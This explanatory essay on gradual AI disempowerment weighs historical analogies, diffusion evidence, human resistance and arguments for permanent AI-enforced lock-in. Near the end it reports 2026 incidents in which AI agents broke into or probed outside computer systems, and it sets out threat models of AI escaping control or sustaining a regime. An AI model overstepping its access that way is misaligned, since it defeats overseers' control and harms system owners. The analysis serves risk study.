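The evidence behind the model is also weak. The erosion rates come from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and individual skills, since no government has yet handed most of its decisions to AI. The paper reports that US federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover after the financial crisis. It puts the 2007 figure at about 86% of all federal spending, which cannot be right because the government spent more than $2 trillion that year. Even a correct figure would show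 only that prevention budgets can stay low after a crisis, not that AI had weakened anyone's judgement.

Crises can also have the opposite effect. In Park and colleagues' simulations, people kept about 13% of their skill when AI never failed, but 35% when it was unavailable a quarter of the time, because each failure gave them practice. The two results are compatible because a flood can weaken a ministry by taking analysts away from their normal work, while a computer failure can strengthen it by making them do that work by hand.

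### Signs and sizes nobody has measured

Crises are one of several cases in which even the direction of the feedback is uncertain. People who lose their jobs may become politically weaker because they have less money for independent newspapers, or they may vote for a party that protects employment. With better AI, members of a parliament may stop reading bills, or they may use it to find a clause that a lobbyist has hidden. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes the joint study of many areas of society as the main contribution of the gradual accounts. But listing connections does not show which of them amplify a loss and which reduce it.

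The strength of the feedback matters just as much. In the model of the economy, the state and culture, a loss of 10 points shrinks to about 7 after ten years if k is 0.08 but grows to about 15 if k is 0.12. No existing measure of human influence is precise enough to distinguish these values, and k could change as AI improves.

A threshold is hard to detect in advance. In the threshold model, people's share of decisions is 1.00, 0.93 and 0.86 at pressures of 0, 0.05 and 0.08. These values lie close to a straight line. A researcher who extended that line to a pressure of 0.11 would predict a share of about 0.82, but the true long-run value is zero.

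Park and colleagues fitted their model to average mathematics scores from seven rounds of international school tests between 2003 and 2022. It explained 92% of the variation, while a smooth decline without a threshold explained 88%. They then fitted it to 15 countries, using internet adoption to represent delegation, but they acknowledge that such data cannot establish a cause. They also say that the evidence supports their rates of skill loss, but that the threshold remains a hypothesis.

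Two proposed tests are whether human skill drops abruptly once AI passes a certain level and whether it fails to recover after the AI is removed. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial came close to running the second test, but it found no clear loss of skill, so it could not show whether a large loss would last.

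## How slow change has run in nature, technology and politics

Nobody has observed a slow AI takeover, so the best evidence on how one might unfold comes from other slow changes. Clear lakes have turned murky after decades of pollution, industries have settled on standards they later found hard to abandon, and Rome became a monarchy while still appointing consuls. In most of these cases, the pressure built gradually but the change came in bursts.

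### Lakes that flip

A shallow lake can stay clear for decades while farms and sewage works add phosphorus to it. Underwater plants hold down the mud and shelter tiny animals that eat algae. But phosphorus feeds the algae, which block the light, and eventually the plants die. Wind and bottom-feeding fish then stir up the mud, which blocks the light new plants need. In 1993, the Dutch ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described clear and murky water as two states, either of which can persist at the same level of pollution.

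Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost most of its underwater plants around 1970. The authorities cut the lake's phosphorus, but the plants came back only in the 1990s, once phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which they had disappeared, an effect called hysteresis. Managers can sometimes speed up such a recovery by netting the fish that stir up the mud.

Such thresholds may be less common than the textbook example suggests. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined 18 long records from nine lakes, one for the algae and one for the small animals in each lake. Only four records fitted a true threshold with hysteresis. Several others jumped, apparently for other reasons, such as a sudden change in conditions. In Lake Washington, the algae appeared to cross a threshold, while the animals that ate them appeared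 to change abruptly without one. O'Brien and colleagues call their classification a best guess, because observations alone cannot prove what caused a jump.

The difference matters for institutions too. If a ministry's officials suddenly make far fewer decisions, the ministry may have lost the people who could train new officials, or it may have signed one large contract with an AI supplier, which it could cancel.

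### Early-warning signals

As a system nears a threshold, it should recover more slowly from small disturbances. A storm that once muddied a lake for a week might now muddy it for a month. Consecutive measurements then resemble each other more closely, even though the measurements vary more widely overall. Ecologists look for these changes as *early-warning signals*.

The signals have given early warning of change in some lakes. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, describes sediment from one lake that had flickered between clear and murky for years before it turned murky for good. It also describes a Wisconsin experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased predation by fish in a lake, and both signals grew stronger before the lake changed state.

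*How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions* surveyed papers from 2014 to 2017 and found that only a few reported that warning signals were absent. But researchers had mostly studied systems they already knew had changed, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often the method gives a false alarm.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested records without a transition. The most successful group of methods, which combined data on several kinds of plankton, was right in 59% of cases with monthly data and 71% with yearly data. Both margins of error included 50%, so these methods may have done no better than chance. A machine-learning tool's results depended on how its designers had scaled its training data. With monthly data, one version detected 92% of the real transitions but correctly classified only 20% of the records without one, while the other detected 12% and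 correctly classified 77%.

Suppose 15 lakes out of 100 are about to flip. The first version would raise about 82 alarms, 68 of them false. The second would miss 13 of the 15 lakes. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) adds that whole classes of systems always show the signals but never flip. A government wanting a similar warning about its officials' skills would face both false alarms and missed warnings, with much less data than ecologists have on plankton.

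### Keyboards and railway gauges

The best-known example of technological lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985) that its designers arranged the letters in the 1870s partly to stop the typewriter's metal arms from jamming. Later machines did not have this problem, but typists had already learned QWERTY, so offices bought QWERTY machines and the next typists learned it too. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy tests in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

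Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). They found that the Navy's tests were badly controlled and that Dvorak, a naval officer at the time, was probably involved in them. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists needed more than 25 days of training on Dvorak's layout just to regain their old speed. After that, they improved less than QWERTY typists who also received extra training. QWERTY had also beaten many rival keyboards in the early years, when buyers still had a choice.

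Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about keyboards. Their evidence is consistent with David's mechanism, since people do learn QWERTY largely because everybody else uses it, but it suggests that the lock-in has done typists very little harm. Anyone who claims that society is locked into a harmful use of AI therefore has to show that a better arrangement exists and would be worth the effort of switching. The stakes could be higher with AI because, unlike a keyboard, it can influence what its users write.

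Britain's railways show how lock-in can favor a widely used standard over one that performs better. In the 1840s, most British lines used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, but the Great Western Railway used one of about 7 feet, and passengers had to change trains where the two met. The wider gauge did better in official speed trials, but the commissioners reviewing the gauges recommended the narrower one, mainly because Britain already had about seven times as many miles of it. Parliament required the narrower gauge for most new lines in the Gauge Act of 1846.

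*Why do we need social singularity?* treats that act as a single political decision that settled the matter. It gives the American Civil War a similar role because the Union's victory helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. Both events changed the course of their networks, but the old gauges lasted for decades. The Great Western ran its last broad-gauge trains in 1892. Much of the American South kept a 5-foot gauge until 1886, when its railways agreed on a date and moved one rail inwards on about 11,500 miles of track in roughly two days.

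A southern railway that changed its track gauge alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours, but the change was cheap once all of them made it together. They could do this because they still employed thousands of people who knew how to lay track.

### How long new technologies took

A technology that people want can also take decades to change how they work. According to IEA's *What we get wrong about technology*, electric motors were good enough to transform American factories in the 1890s, but productivity did not surge until the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings and differently trained workers.

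David (1989) used this history in *Computer and Dynamo* to argue that economists were judging computers too early. He reported in a version published a year later that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half.

The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain gained much from steam only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it had been a small part of the economy. If a technology doubles productivity in industries that produce 2% of output, total output rises by only about 2%. If those industries produce 30% of output, it rises by about 30%. A technology can therefore transform a few industries for years with little effect on national statistics.

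Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long technologies take to reach different countries in "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), which covers 15 technologies and 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the delay was shorter for newer technologies. The 45 years cover only the time until a technology first arrives, and a country can have a few tractors long before most of its farmers use one. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in how soon technologies arrived but widened in how intensively people used them.

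The spread of electric motors was nearly smooth and never reversed, but factory owners chose each step and decided what the motors were used for.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread in much the same way. They think that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but that its effects will take decades because better AI removes only some of the obstacles. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the case they first made in an essay in April 2025.

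In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides technological change into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that reads medical scans very accurately. Somebody still has to connect it to hospital records, doctors have to learn when to doubt it, insurers have to agree to pay, and a court or legislature has to decide who is liable for a mistake. Making the system more intelligent does not speed up the legislature. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

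AI development may also be limited by how quickly people put AI to use. Self-driving cars improve through driving, and developers can put more of them on the road only as the existing ones prove safe. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside account of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, interprets this to mean that each round of progress must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument even to AI that improves its own design, because changing the design does not change the customers and regulators.

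In their view, AI does harm when somebody deploys it, so employers, courts and voters can intervene at that point.

Evidence from 2024 and 2025 gave them considerable support. Narayanan cites figures showing that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in each hour they used AI. Most American doctors said they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe notes. The share who asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. In a 2025 study of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to chatbots, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found time savings of about 3% and no measurable effect on pay or hours.

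Other evidence points to faster change. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who produced the estimate of working hours, also found that Americans had taken up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new capabilities now reach hundreds of millions of people at once, whereas people in the 1990s had to buy an expensive computer before they could use the internet. They think this removes only one of several delays, and that adoption feels faster than it is because people must constantly decide whether to use the latest feature.

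One of their own examples is less reassuring than they suggest. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day. Then GPT-5 began to choose for them, and Sam Altman said in August 2025 that the daily share had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among paying subscribers. The company had changed a default setting, and users did not have to retrain or reorganise anything. Delegation could spread in the same way if a supplier updates its software to send the routine replies it used to draft.

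Habits can also change quickly when no laws or buildings have to change first, as the drop in Stack Overflow questions after ChatGPT's release suggests. Countries may move at different speeds too. *Why do we need social singularity?* predicts lasting differences between the European Union's stricter rules, China's binding controls and the mostly voluntary American approach. Such differences make a uniform worldwide takeover less likely, unless fast adopters gain enough of an advantage to force the others to follow.

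*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that AI must resemble earlier technologies. With electric motors, the delay in factories lasted thirty years largely because people had to redesign them and train workers. A capable enough AI could do much of that itself. But it could not pass a law, so the delay would shrink most in lightly regulated businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Surveys of people using chatbots in 2024 cannot show how fast firms will adopt systems that carry out whole projects.

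Slow diffusion would be stronger evidence against an abrupt takeover than against a gradual one, which requires only that people keep delegating to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe one of the mechanisms behind a gradual takeover. They write that competition in law and scientific research is so strong that productivity gains from AI feed an arms race without benefiting society much. Each side in a lawsuit can file twice as many documents, but neither is better off, and neither can stop without falling behind. Slow diffusion gives institutions time to respond, and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the gradual accounts mainly about whether institutions will use that time.

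### Long calm and sudden bursts in policy

American institutions have often left a problem alone for years and then acted all at once. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones documented this pattern in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Politicians can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so they leave most to small groups of specialists, who make minor adjustments. A large change comes when outsiders change how the public sees a subject and take it to other committees, courts or levels of government.

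Nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s, the industry, its regulator and a friendly congressional committee presented it as cheap, clean energy, and few other people took an interest. From the late 1960s, critics turned it into a safety and environmental issue and found allies in the courts and the states. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, and after 1978 American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost thirty years. Support had already weakened before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

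Jones and Baumgartner later found the same pattern in federal budgets. Most programmes' budgets barely changed from year to year, but very large changes were far more common than a bell curve would predict.

A long quiet period in which ministries delegate to AI would therefore not prove that the public had accepted the delegation. Voters might suddenly notice and reverse much of it. But sudden change can also increase delegation, as when a government hands emergency decisions to AI during a crisis. Moreover, critics of nuclear power could turn to the courts and the states, which the industry did not control.

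### A century of corporate concentration

Business concentration comes much closer to a steady drift. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used tax statistics to estimate the largest companies' share of American business. The top 1% of corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018, while the share held by the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. The table gives the average share of the top 1% in three decades.

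| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

Manufacturing became concentrated mostly before the 1970s, and services and trade mostly afterwards. Kwon and colleagues warn that people who look only at recent decades may mistake an old trend for a new one. Globalisation does not fully explain the trend, since manufacturing became concentrated fastest before globalisation took off.

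The "top 1%" of corporations meant about 4,600 companies in 1930 and 58,000 in 2010, because the total number of corporations grew from 463,000 to 5.8 million. Kwon and colleagues found similar trends when they followed a fixed number of companies, but they note that studies of the 20 or so largest firms tend to find weaker trends. Their data therefore show that thousands of large companies together gained economic weight, but not that a handful gained control.

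The data also don't measure market power. When a national chain opens a shop in a town that had only one, concentration can rise nationally while people in the town get more choice. Profit margins went up and down over the century without a long-term trend.

The data are even weaker evidence about political power. During the same century, American women won the vote, and Congress passed the Voting Rights Act to protect Black citizens' right to vote in the South. Large companies may also have gained influence through lobbying, but a company's share of assets doesn't measure that influence.

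Employment became concentrated much more slowly. The top 1% of firms by number of employees had 55% of all workers in 1979 and around 60% in the 2010s. Kwon and colleagues link this to other research finding that leading firms produce more with fewer workers. If AI strengthens that tendency, large companies could keep growing while depending on fewer people, though the data do not yet show such a shift.

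### Rome keeps its consuls

Rome lost its republic over about a century. Its generals increasingly recruited poor men. The Senate would not reliably give these soldiers land when they retired, so they looked to their commanders for it. In 88 BC, Sulla led such an army against Rome itself. Julius Caesar started another civil war in 49 BC and became dictator for life. His heir Octavian had defeated the last of his rivals by 30 BC.

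Octavian, soon to be called Augustus, then avoided the title that had helped get Caesar killed. In 27 BC he announced that he was returning the state to the Senate and people, and the Senate gave him command of the provinces where most of the legions stood. Four years later he gave up the consulship but took the powers of a tribune, which let him propose laws and veto other officials. He later claimed to have held no more formal power than his colleagues in any office, only more influence. Citizens kept electing consuls until his successor Tiberius moved the elections to the Senate, and Rome still had consuls more than 500 years later.

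A Roman who checked only the list of offices would have missed the change. Soldiers' loyalty shifted and the offices later lost their power, both slowly, but the decades of civil war in between were obvious to everyone.

Several Romans tried to restore the old system. Sulla strengthened the Senate and retired, but politicians undid important parts of his settlement within about ten years. Caesar's assassins left the armies dependent on their generals, and another civil war followed. When officers murdered the emperor Caligula in AD 41, senators discussed restoring the Republic, but the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's own troops, had already chosen Claudius. The historian Tacitus observed that few people who had seen the Republic were still alive when Augustus died, 27 years before Caligula's murder.

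Emperors still needed the support of soldiers, who could overthrow an emperor who displeased them. Rome had four emperors in AD 69 as rival armies backed competing claimants. One-man rule survived, but few emperors could feel safe.

### A company takes over Bengal

The East India Company had traded in Bengal for about a century when it fought the province's ruler, the nawab, at Plassey in 1757. Its commander, Robert Clive, had about 3,000 men against a much larger army. He won largely because one of the nawab's generals, Mir Jafar, had agreed to hold back his troops in return for the throne. Powerful Indian bankers supported the plot for their own reasons.

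Without declaring itself the government, the Company installed Mir Jafar as nawab, then replaced him when he could not pay what it wanted. After the Company won another victory in 1764, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The nawab remained responsible for criminal justice and policing, at least on paper. Indian officials continued to collect the revenue until the Company took over more directly in 1772. The Company issued coins in the emperor's name until 1835.

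Each arrangement suited someone who could have refused it, but the trading company gained much of its power through two battles. The case also clearly shows the difference between formal authority and actual control, since the company ran the treasury and the army while a nawab remained ruler in name.

Parliament took power from the Company in stages too. It began regulating the Company in 1773, after the Company had needed a government loan, and set up a board of ministers to supervise it in 1784. Parliament ended most of the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its trading business altogether in 1833. Company rule then ended suddenly. Much of the Company's Indian army rebelled in 1857, and after a brutal war the Crown took over the Company's territories in 1858.

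Bengalis gained little control when power passed from a British company to the British state. If a government nationalised an AI company that had come to run its public services, citizens might likewise have no more say than before.

### How well the scenarios fit

The table compares the human cases by what changed slowly, what changed suddenly and whose work the new arrangement still required.

| Case | Slow part | Sudden part | Whose work it needed |
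|---|---|---|---|
| Railway gauges | Separate networks grew | A law in Britain, two days of conversion in the South | Track-layers and engineers |
| Electric motors | Owners rebuilt factories | Little | Factory workers |
| Nuclear policy | Critics found new allies | Orders for reactors stopped | Officials, judges and voters |
| Corporate concentration | Large firms' share of assets rose | Little | Employees and customers |
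| Rome | Soldiers' loyalty shifted, offices lost their meaning | Civil wars | Soldiers and taxpayers |
| Bengal | The Company took over functions of the state | Plassey, the war of 1764 and the revolt of 1857 | Indian soldiers, tax collectors and farmers |

Sudden breaks accompany slow pressure often enough that a realistic AI scenario should probably include some. The two smoothest cases, electric motors and corporate concentration, changed the economy without taking away anyone's vote. In the two cases where people clearly lost political power, armies fought over it. None of these cases is a clear precedent for a smooth, one-way loss of political control, so writers who predict one need to explain why nothing would interrupt it.

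This is weaker evidence than it looks, because these cases are famous partly for their drama. A town council that slowly lost its powers to a ministry would leave few records, and few people would think to compare it with Rome. Breaks also don't necessarily help. The civil wars gave Romans several chances to see what was happening, but each war weakened the Republic further.

The analogy is weakest on labour. Every arrangement in the table depended on people who could refuse to do their part, and no past empire could have replaced them with obedient machines. Some of the largest reversals began with such refusals. The East India Company lost control of much of northern India within weeks because tens of thousands of its soldiers stopped obeying it.

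## What pushes back, and what could make a loss permanent

People have brought down past regimes by refusing to cooperate, so an account of a slow AI takeover has to explain why they would not stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the leading accounts barely address this. He examines the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that in both, feedback only makes matters worse while the public remains passive.

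### What the scenarios leave out

People react to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, if a company lays off staff after a bad business decision and the public blames AI, AI companies will still face the anger.

People also organise, and Jedlička imagines two camps, one of people whose income depends on AI and one of people who have lost work or independence to it. Many of those who lose work will be highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the weavers displaced by earlier machines. People's private lives could also draw them into either camp. In a study by Nozawa and colleagues, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not even speak, and people with such attachments might defend AI. Others may resent a machine that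 watches and directs them, and push back to recover their freedom.

Jedlička suggests that the European Union's social protections could soften job losses, while China's Communist Party can restrict both the technology and what people read about it. Open conflict could overturn the existing order, but a government that crushes a revolt may secure that order for decades.

Jedlička calls one possible result a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so far that it transforms society. A social singularity is a break in social life that people bring about because they expect that point to arrive. Suppose a government forecasts that machines will do most accounting within five years. Accountants who believe the forecast strike at once and win a law requiring a human signature on every audit, which makes the forecast fail. Under his definition,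 ordinary protest or regulatory delay does not count unless it redirects how people develop, use or govern AI.

Jedlička's criticism is fair to Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which hardly anyone fights back, but less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who give reasons for expecting resistance to fail. He offers no probabilities and says he has not turned his mechanisms into a method for building scenarios. He accepts that events could follow the gradual story for years before unrest interrupted them, so his argument widens the range of plausible futures without ruling out the gradual one.

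The economic historian Karl Polanyi described an earlier case of such resistance in *The Great Transformation* (1944). As markets in land and labour spread through 19th-century Britain, people pushed for protection and won public health rules, legal trade unions and limits on factory hours. Polanyi called this a counter-movement and thought it arose without a central plan. He argued that slowing a change can be worthwhile even if nobody can stop it, because families gain time to find other work. But he counted fascism among the reactions to market society. A backlash against AI could likewise bring to power a ruler who promises protection but keeps control of the AI systems for himself.

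### What resistance has achieved

From 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines that they blamed for low pay and lost work. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent in thousands of troops, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. But the machines kept spreading. In Yorkshire, where Luddites had attacked machines that trimmed woollen cloth, the number of mechanical shears rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817, when about a third of the county's shearmen had no work, according to figures cited by the historian E. P. Thompson.

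The Swing rioters did better. In 1830, farmworkers across southern and eastern England destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, which had taken away their main winter job. The courts sent many of them to prison or to Australia as convicts. Yet in their history of the riots, Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale for years. One likely reason is that farmers with plenty of cheap labour gained little from threshing machines, whereas mill owners gained a lot from theirs. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck later found that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament passed the Reform Act in 1832, but most farmworkers did not get the vote until 1884.

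In 2023, Hollywood's writers won limits on how studios could use AI. The Writers Guild of America ended a 148-day strike with a contract that barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work, making writers use AI, or giving them AI-written material without telling them. The contract did not ban AI or settle whether studios could train it on old scripts. It lasted only three years, so the writers had to bargain for these terms again in 2026.

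The reactions of 2026 have mostly produced delays and promises so far.

| Reaction | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|
| AI company employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | None directly, since a letter binds nobody |
| OpenAI's two-week pause in part of its training, announced in August | A delay at most: customers began to receive its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September |
| OpenAI's wider pause in September | OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in extra safeguards |
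| OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, reported in September | The company dropped a public release planned for October |
| New York's RAISE Act, on the safety of advanced AI | None yet, because it takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord with six technology companies, 29 September | Companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce this in court |

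OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents had broken into or probed outside computer systems. The pauses addressed the danger of AI escaping control, but they did not stop insurers or ministries from handing more tasks to models already on sale. New York's law likewise regulates the developers of the most advanced systems and does not reserve any work for people. Illinois reserved one kind of work for people in August 2025, when it banned AI from providing therapy.

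Amodei's remark about slowing deployment where it threatens jobs came closer to addressing the gradual problem, but it did not commit his company to any action. The events of 2026 do not yet amount to a social singularity by Jedlička's own standard.

### When a strike no longer hurts

The screenwriters won because the studios needed scripts. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose this kind of leverage as employers turn to AI. Boycotts would weaken too, because households would buy a smaller share of what companies sell. A company with a terrible reputation struggles to recruit good staff today, but it could use AI instead.

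Suppose a strike by an insurer's claims staff costs the company £2 million a week, and the staff want a job guarantee that would cost it £20 million. The insurer should give in if it expects the strike to last more than ten weeks. Once software handles 90% of claims, the same strike costs £200,000 a week, and the staff would have to hold out for nearly two years.

Soldiers' reluctance matters even more. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Within hours, legislators got inside and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the vote had been possible because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines that reliably obeyed the president would have carried out those orders in full, though they might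 have refused from the start if they had been instructed to put the constitution above him, so a great deal depends on who writes their instructions.

Both Jedlička and Kulveit's group could be right, but at different times. People have the most leverage before machines can replace them, but most will not be angry until they have lost something. Resistance therefore has its best chance if people act on a forecast, as they do in a social singularity, though a forecast is easier to dismiss than the actual loss of a job.

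### How often countries have recovered

In "When autocratization is reversed" (2025), Marina Nord and colleagues at the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, counted how often countries recover from a slide toward dictatorship. They used an index that scores electoral democracy from 0 to 1. A sustained fall of at least 0.1 counts as an episode of *autocratisation*. If a comparable rise follows closely, the whole episode counts as a "U-turn". For example, a country that fell from 0.70 to 0.55 and soon climbed back to 0.70 would have made a U-turn.

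One study found 102 U-turns between 1900 and 2023, in which a country that was becoming more autocratic turned back towards democracy. These made up 52% of all episodes of autocratisation, and 73% of those in the last 30 years. In 90% of the U-turns, democracy returned to its earlier level or rose above it. These results are evidence against the claim that a political loss of influence is usually irreversible.

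Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr reported a less encouraging result in "The Myth of Democratic Resilience" (2025). They found that nearly 90% of recoveries since 1994 did not last five years. The two findings are compatible, because Nord's team measured how much a country's democracy recovered and Bianchi's team measured whether the recovery lasted.

Both studies describe governments that still needed human police, officials and taxpayers. Opponents recovered power by winning elections that officials agreed to count honestly, or by filling the streets until the security forces hesitated. The numbers are a poor guide to what might happen once governments no longer depend on such people, though they are a good guide until then.

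### How a loss could become permanent

Governments have eventually fallen because rulers die, followers rebel, ideas change or neighbours invade. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could remove each of these causes, making it feasible for an institution to pursue a fixed goal for millions of years. They say much less about how likely this is.

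Such an institution would first have to preserve its goal. Written constitutions leave gaps that later judges fill in their own way. An AI system trained to understand a constitution could instead rule on new cases as the founders intended, and copies of it could be stored in many places. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year. If the institution compares nine copies every year and replaces any that differ from the majority, the majority will be wrong about once in 80 million years. This assumes that copies are corrupted independently.

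The institution would also need obedient enforcers. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality. Copies of it could then fill the Politburo, the police and the army, so nobody in a position to overthrow him would want to, and his death would change little.

Even a copy might change its mind as it learned about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original version whenever a difficult case arises, which MacAskill compares to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means. The institution could also brief several copies differently and check whether they agree. If some argument kept changing their minds, the institution could forbid anyone to study it, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

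Ordinary people would find it very hard to rebel. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of one AI system watching each person. In 2022, renting roughly the computing power of a human brain cost around $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year, far more than the average person's income. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and one more decade at those rates would cut the annual cost to between $300 and $15,000. MacAskill thinks a future dictator might not need surveillance, because most citizens could be AI systems designed to approve of the regime.

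Foreign rivals are the remaining threat to a regime, but a world government would have none. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another, and each regime would be safe within its borders. New inventions could still upset the balance, unless the people in charge controlled research or there was little left to invent.

A regime would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then uses those to secure forty more. Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10% in the first term and halves with each term after that, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10% per term while the terms keep doubling in length, the government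 will eventually fall, but it has about a 48% chance of lasting at least 1,270 years, which would be little different from permanent for the people living under it.

### Reasons to doubt it

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI system keep a goal reliably for even a few years. Finnveden and colleagues consider this the least certain part of their argument. They reply that a regime without competitors could use slow and expensive methods to check its systems, and that human-level AI would be enough. They think that if people never solve the problem, AI systems with the wrong goals are more likely to end up in charge than people are.

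Identical copies also share weaknesses. A hacker who found a way to corrupt one of Stalin's copies could corrupt them all, so voting among them would not help. Finnveden and colleagues name computer security as their main uncertainty about how much control a regime would need.

Death from aging may do little to limit how long dictators rule. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when it was cited, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age, evidently because most dictators lose power in other ways. But the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. If both are right, preventing death from aging would do more to preserve a regime's ideas than to keep its leader in office.

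The lock-in argument also conflicts with the usual explanation of a slow takeover, in which competition between companies and states forces people to delegate to AI. Lock-in requires this competition to end, or at least to stop threatening those in charge. While it continues, rivals could displace any arrangement, though ordinary people might have no influence under any of them. A slow takeover could therefore last a long time without a permanent ruler, simply because people could no longer do the work they had handed over.

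Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. But in *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

The argument that a regime could last millions of years depends on a series of technologies that nobody has built. Lasting several lifetimes would require far less, mainly enforcers who do not disobey and no rival strong enough to interfere. This shorter-lived regime is the possibility to take seriously when judging whether a gradual loss could be undone.

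### Keeping human influence

Some kinds of permanence could protect people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Machines might then enforce a rule that citizens can always dismiss their government. Such a rule would be hard to write, because voters can also choose to give up their power.

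Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to limit the influence of AI before that stage. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions, keep AI out of certain areas and restrict its right to own assets. Governments could tax income generated by AI to pay for human participation in important fields. The more burdensome such rules are, the more people will try to get round them. A bank that must have a person approve every loan could hire someone to click "approve" 2,000 times a day. A country that enforced the rule properly might fall behind one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect these measures to serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

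Other proposals would make people more politically effective. Democratic procedures could become faster and more representative. AI systems that draft laws could be required to write text that people can understand without a machine's help. Each citizen could also have an AI delegate that follows legislation and bargains on their behalf. This would let people keep up with automated institutions, provided that the delegates were loyal and the institutions had some reason to respond to them.

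Proposals that use the leverage people have now seem strongest. A union can bargain over automation while its members are still hard to replace, and a parliament can decide who may command automated forces before the army depends on them. These protections would need renewal, as the screenwriters' did, and later negotiators may have less leverage.

MacAskill warns that the possible actions he lists in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) "aren't deeply vetted". Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They call for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning ways to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests. They also admit that nobody has a convincing picture of what such a society would look like, so it isn't yet clear what a plan should aim for.

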